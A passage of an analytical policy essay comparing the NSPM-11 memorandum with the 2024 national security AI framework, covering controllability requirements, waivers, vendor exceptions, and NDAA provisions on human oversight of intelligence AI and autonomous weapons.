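Section 2(d) makes "commanders, directors, and heads of agencies" responsible for ensuring that "these obligations are met at every level of command". The section sets out those obligations in the two preceding sentences. Agencies may not use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unlawful surveillance, and their use of AI must respect civil liberties, the Constitution and privacy law.

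The accountability rule in section 2(d) is narrower than the one in the 2024 framework, which required agencies to make particular people accountable for decisions and actions based on AI. Under section 2(d), an agency head is accountable if the agency uses AI for unlawful surveillance. But if an AI tool wrongly flags an employee as an insider threat but no law is broken, the section doesn't require the agency to say who is responsible. In the armed forces, a commander would normally be responsible anyway.

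All AI that the agencies adopt must be "designed to be reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". A system is controllable if it is possible to monitor its operation and results and to "take corrective action as needed".

A controllable system gives people the means to oversee it, but nobody has to use them. In the insider-threat example, the tool would be controllable if it logged every account it suspended and staff could reverse a suspension or switch the tool off. The agency would meet the requirement even if nobody ever opened the log. The 2024 framework had the opposite weakness, because it required people to consider or oversee AI-based decisions but did not require that they be able to stop the system.

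The new requirement is stronger than the old one in two ways. It applies to all AI that national security agencies adopt, so an agency can't avoid it by deciding that a tool is not high-impact. NSPM-11 also gives no official the power to waive it. A rule that required both a controllable system and a person to watch it would be better than either requirement alone.

The table shows how far NSPM-11 covers the other main safeguards.

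| 2024 safeguard | Closest requirement in NSPM-11 |
|---|---|
| Human oversight | AI designed so that people can monitor and correct it |
| Realistic testing | "Rigorous" testing, with officials to submit standard methods by 3 October 2026 |
| Operator training | A training curriculum on AI's capabilities and limits by 3 October 2026 |
| Risk and impact assessment | A joint risk management strategy by 3 October 2026, but no assessment of each use |
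| Bias | A ban on embedding "ideological bias", and existing law |
| Independent evaluation | None stated |
| Reporting channels for staff | None stated |
| Inventory of high-impact AI | None stated, though the new governance policy must include reporting requirements |

The risk management strategy is mostly about security. Its purpose is to keep critical AI systems confidential, intact and available. An agency could follow it fully and still use an accurate, secure model to make decisions that no human reviews.

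### How much changed

In its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, the White House justified the repeal by calling NSM-25 an "outdated document" that burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates" and made the military dependent on single vendors. The fact sheet doesn't give an example of a system the framework delayed. Agencies with an urgent need could have waived the safeguards, which makes serious delays less likely, but completing twelve practices for each system must have taken staff some time.

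The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that NSPM-11 gives "lip service" to constitutional rights but little guidance on how agencies should protect them. EPIC sees nothing in the new memorandum comparable to the framework's prohibitions and safeguards.

EPIC also objects to section 2(d)'s reference to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens". Constitutional and privacy protections also apply to noncitizens who are US persons, such as permanent residents. The memorandum can't take those rights away, but an official who followed its wording closely might pay less attention to the rights of a permanent resident whom an AI tool has flagged.

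Two former officials, Nguyen and Horowitz, are more favorable in their separate assessments in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*. Horowitz sees "more continuity than change" and points out that experts from both parties have long wanted humans to stay responsible for military AI. He questions whether people will trust this White House to carry out such a policy, given its view of executive power.

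Nguyen thinks the memorandum requires both speed and safeguards. He reads it as requiring that an AI system be "tested before deployment, monitored while it runs, and severable the moment it goes wrong". That would be a good standard, but on monitoring it goes further than the memorandum, which requires only that monitoring be possible.

Horowitz is right about the principles, since both Presidents wanted accountable humans and reliable systems, but EPIC is right about the working rules. Under the framework, an official with a high-impact system had to follow twelve specific practices and needed a signed waiver to skip one. Under NSPM-11, the same official has to meet general aims, which leave little to waive because an agency can usually argue that it is already meeting them.

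The repeal also ended the framework's prohibitions, including the rule that required a human in the loop for a President's decisions on nuclear weapons. NSPM-11 does not mention nuclear weapons. Other policies may still require human control over them, and the memorandum does not encourage agencies to remove it.

### The governance policy due in September 2026

Section 3(c) of NSPM-11 could restore some of the detail. It ordered the Committee on National Security Systems and OMB's director to issue, within 90 days (by 3 September 2026), a policy on governing AI in national security systems. They had to coordinate with the President's science adviser and consult the intelligence agencies.

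No such policy seems to have been published by early December. The committee may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued the policy only to agencies, since NSPM-11 does not require publication. Trump also ordered a classified annex to NSPM-11, due by the same date, so some of the new rules would be secret in any case. The 2024 framework was public from the day the White House issued it, so outsiders could criticize its waiver clause.

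The committee is an odd choice for this work, because it mainly deals with cybersecurity. Trump re-established it in NSPM-12, which he signed on 12 June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed National Policy for the Cybersecurity of National Security Systems* (2026). The White House gave it four members:

- the Secretary of War
- the Director of National Intelligence
- the Director of OMB
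- the Director of the National Security Agency.

The first three act through their chief information officers, and the fourth through a deputy. A member of the National Security Council staff chairs the committee. Other officials, including the Attorney General and the CIA Director, can recommend advisers to it, but no privacy or civil liberties officer has a guaranteed role. The framework had required each agency's AI Governance Board to include one.

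The committee had other work that summer. Trump gave it 30 days to revise its own procedures, 60 days to publish a list of priorities and 90 days to review all of its existing policies. The AI policy was due a week before the policy review was due.

One advantage of the committee is that NSPM-12 requires every agency that owns or operates a national security system to comply with its directives. OMB oversees compliance by civilian agencies outside the intelligence community. But NSPM-12 also bars implementing measures that "impede the conduct or support" of military or intelligence activities. If the committee used its NSPM-12 powers to issue the AI policy, an agency could try to cite that clause against a safeguard that slowed its operations. If that worked, the agency would have a broad exception without needing a waiver.

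#### Would a new policy keep the waiver?

The new policy should, "to the extent appropriate", be as consistent as possible with the civilian rules in M-25-21. M-25-21 lets Chief AI Officers waive safeguards, so a policy that follows it closely would keep the waiver. It would probably also keep the requirement for a written determination and drop the framework's one-year limit on waivers, because civilian waivers don't expire.

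The drafters could also leave the waiver out, because they would not need one if they wrote loose safeguards or let agencies decide which ones to follow. NSPM-11 doesn't mention Chief AI Officers or minimum practices, and the phrase "to the extent appropriate" lets the drafters depart from M-25-21. Without the policy's text, outsiders can say only that a Chief AI Officer waiver is likely if the safeguards are mandatory.

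After the policy appears, agencies must update their own rules and review them every year. An agency whose old guidance still required human review could therefore keep, weaken or drop that requirement, depending on the new policy.

### Exceptions for vendors

NSPM-11 contains a waiver that covers companies, not AI safeguards. Section 3(b) lets an agency head keep a contractor or subcontractor that the agency would otherwise have to drop for repeatedly acting against the memorandum's policies. The relationship must be necessary for national security, for example because a current operation depends on the company or the company shares intelligence about threats.

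The agency head must report each exception in writing to the National Security Adviser and the President's science adviser within 30 days, and cannot delegate this task to a Chief AI Officer.

Nguyen and Horowitz connect section 3(b) to the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic. According to Nguyen, the dispute began when Anthropic refused to drop two contract terms that barred the use of its model in lethal autonomous weapons and in mass surveillance of people in the United States. The Pentagon, which wanted to use the model for all lawful purposes, designated the company a supply-chain risk. Hegseth's January strategy had already ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its contracts for AI services within 180 days.

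An exception under section 3(b) lets an agency keep a supplier, but it doesn't excuse the agency from testing the supplier's AI or making sure it is controllable. The exception could even preserve some human oversight. If a company's contract forbids customers to let its model fire weapons, an agency that keeps the company as a supplier might have to respect that limit.

Nguyen thinks the dispute left unresolved whether AI companies, the executive branch, the courts or Congress should decide what the government may do with AI. He thinks Congress should.

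### Duties that only Congress can repeal

A President can't rescind a statute, so the AI provisions in the annual defense authorization acts survived the repeal. The act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, has nearly two dozen of them, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). Many are meant to speed up adoption, and others require the Pentagon to develop standards and policies for its use of AI.

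#### Intelligence agencies

Section 6602(e) of the U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) requires the heads of intelligence agencies to track how their AI performs. They must evaluate its efficacy, safety, fairness, transparency, accountability, appropriateness, lawfulness and trustworthiness, whether the agency buys the AI or builds it.

This duty is broader than the framework's in that it covers all of an agency's AI, including tools that are not high-impact. But Congress did not define the eight qualities, set a schedule or require the agency to act on a bad result. An agency head could find a model unfair and keep using it without violating section 6602(e), though other laws might prohibit the use.

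Under section 6603, the intelligence community's testing standards must be "in proportion to risk", with benchmarks for common uses such as machine translation and recognizing objects in images. The section also requires a secure computing environment where agencies can test models before buying them. It requires the Director of National Intelligence to apply the community's AI policies as far as possible to publicly available models, including commercial ones, that agencies run on classified systems.

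Neither section has a waiver clause, so both are firmer than the framework's practices on evaluation and testing, which a Chief AI Officer could waive. But neither requires human oversight, and section 6603's new provisions apply only to the intelligence community. They don't cover the State Department's non-intelligence offices or the Army's combat units, for example.

Congress handled exceptions more carefully in section 6604, which orders the removal of the Chinese AI app DeepSeek from the intelligence community's national security systems. The Director's standards must allow exceptions for research and national security, but they must also include measures to reduce the risk whenever an agency uses one, a condition the 2024 waiver clause lacked.

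Another provision in the act could alert Congress to the loss of human oversight in a particular program. Section 6522 requires the FBI Director to tell several congressional committees about any material change to the procedure for adding people to the terrorist watchlist, within 30 days after it takes effect. Letting a model add names without an analyst's review would almost certainly be a material change. The committees would learn of it much sooner than they would have learned of a waiver from an annual Section 803 report.

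#### Autonomous weapons

Section 1061 concerns waivers of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. When there is an urgent military need, the deputy defense secretary can waive the directive's senior-level review of a weapon, but not the legal review.

The Secretary must notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of any waiver, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061*. The notice must give the reason, describe the weapon or technology and state how long the waiver should last. It must be unclassified, though the Secretary can add a classified annex.

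The table compares this waiver with the other three.

| Waiver | What it excuses | Who grants it | Time limit | Required report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 framework (ended June 2026) | Minimum practices for one AI application or component | Chief AI Officer | One year, renewable | Agency leadership immediately, and the department head and National Security Adviser within three days |
| Barrier Removal Board | Requirements that are not in statute | The board, under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering | None stated | None stated |
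| NSPM-11 vendor exception | Ending a company's contract | Agency head | One year | National Security Adviser and science adviser within 30 days |
| Directive 3000.09 | Senior review of an autonomous weapon | Deputy defense secretary | None in section 1061, but the notice must give the expected duration | Defense committees within 30 days |

Only the weapons waiver must be reported to Congress individually. The report goes directly to the Armed Services Committees, which might never have seen one on a waiver of the 2024 framework.

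Section 1061 requires notice of waivers but does not require the review itself. It applies to the current directive "or any successor", so the Pentagon can't end the notice requirement by issuing a new version. However, a new version could weaken or drop the review, and then nobody would need a waiver. The Pentagon might also avoid giving notice of a decision by the Barrier Removal Board by arguing that it was not a waiver "under" the directive, although Congress would have good grounds to object.

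In NSPM-11, Trump ordered an update to the directive by 3 September 2026 and a review every year after that. No new version seems to be public. Horowitz, who helped with an earlier revision, told NOTUS in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that he was not very worried about the update because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons.

A Pentagon official told NOTUS that the department keeps a human "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the directive reflects this. That claim goes further than the directive, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but not a person's approval for every shot.

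### The defense bill for fiscal year 2027

Congress came closer to imposing a real duty of human oversight in the next year's bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft on 10 June 2026, five days after the repeal. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would require the Pentagon to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". It would also require that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force".

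Directive 3000.09 has the same wording on human judgment but no clear definition of it. The Senate draft tries to give it some content by listing what the systems must have:

- supervision by human operators
- a way to intervene or shut the system down
- fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control
- enough monitoring data for the people in control
- records of the data and logic the system used to select targets.

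These requirements are firmer than those in the 2024 framework, which did not guarantee a way to intervene or require a fail-safe. After a bad strike, the records would also help an investigator find out whether the model or the operator made the mistake.

NOTUS reported that the bill doesn't explain what human judgment would look like in practice. The criticism is still fair, because the draft describes the equipment better than the person's job. A commander could have a working off switch and monitoring data and still approve each target in a few seconds. NOTUS also wrote that Anthropic's Claude reportedly helped organize 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the US war with Iran, or about one every 86 seconds. Many people can review targets at the same time, but at that rate the time each person has to review a target matters.

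The Senate draft would also:

- ban the use of AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon
- forbid the military to use AI to track constitutionally protected groups or individuals in the United States
- write the Pentagon's existing review process for autonomous weapons into law
- create a collection of data on failures, unintended behavior and near misses.

The nuclear ban is narrower than the framework's rule, which covered steps in both informing and carrying out the President's decision. The draft doesn't include the ban on AI choosing nuclear targets that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. Its protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in other Democratic proposals.

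The testing provisions would require the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that the systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts. The department's budget request, however, would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

The draft had support from both parties. It largely follows a bill by Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the committee's Republican majority accepted. The draft does not oppose autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. It covers only the military, so it would not restore human oversight of AI that the State Department or the Department of Homeland Security uses to screen travelers. Neither NOTUS nor the Arms Control Association mentions a clause that would let officials waive the rules on human judgment.

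#### The December text

The compromise bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), has a print date of 8 December 2026. It includes a section for a joint explanatory statement, which negotiators from the two chambers use to explain what they agreed. The bill was still a draft for Representative Mike Rogers of Alabama to introduce, with the bill number and committee left blank. Both chambers still had to pass it, and the President had to sign it.

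The bill's first two titles, on procurement and research, contain several sections on autonomous systems, including standards for autonomous defenses against small drones, autonomy requirements for unmanned surface vessels and a plan for reconnaissance units that rely on drones. None of the section headings in those titles mentions human judgment, human oversight or a waiver. The negotiators may still have kept the Senate's language, because Congress often puts such rules in a later title of general provisions, as it did with section 1061 of the previous act.

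The December bill also contains an intelligence authorization act, so it could include the House Intelligence Committee's proposal to establish the intelligence community's Chief AI Officer in law, if the negotiators accepted it. A President could then not abolish the post by memorandum, but the proposal would not restore the officer's former duty to enforce the minimum practices.

#### Should Congress write the rules?

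Horowitz and Nguyen both want Congress to act. Horowitz told NOTUS that Congress could make a difference by passing a law on "the centrality of the human" in decisions about force. Nguyen wants lawmakers to adopt NSPM-11's main assurance and accountability measures, its ban on unlawful domestic surveillance, and the revised weapons rules once the Pentagon issues them. He also wants funding for independent evaluation, without which agencies can't easily verify that a system meets the standard.

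Horowitz also notes a growing concern that parts of the administration might not feel bound by rules that Congress sets.

Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that AI moves so fast a policy can be outdated within six months. This is a good argument against writing technical details into law, such as a required error rate for a particular kind of model. The argument is weaker against requiring that a person be able to stop a weapon, because that rule will still make sense when the models change. Congress also passes a defense authorization act every year, so it can correct a rule that turns out badly.
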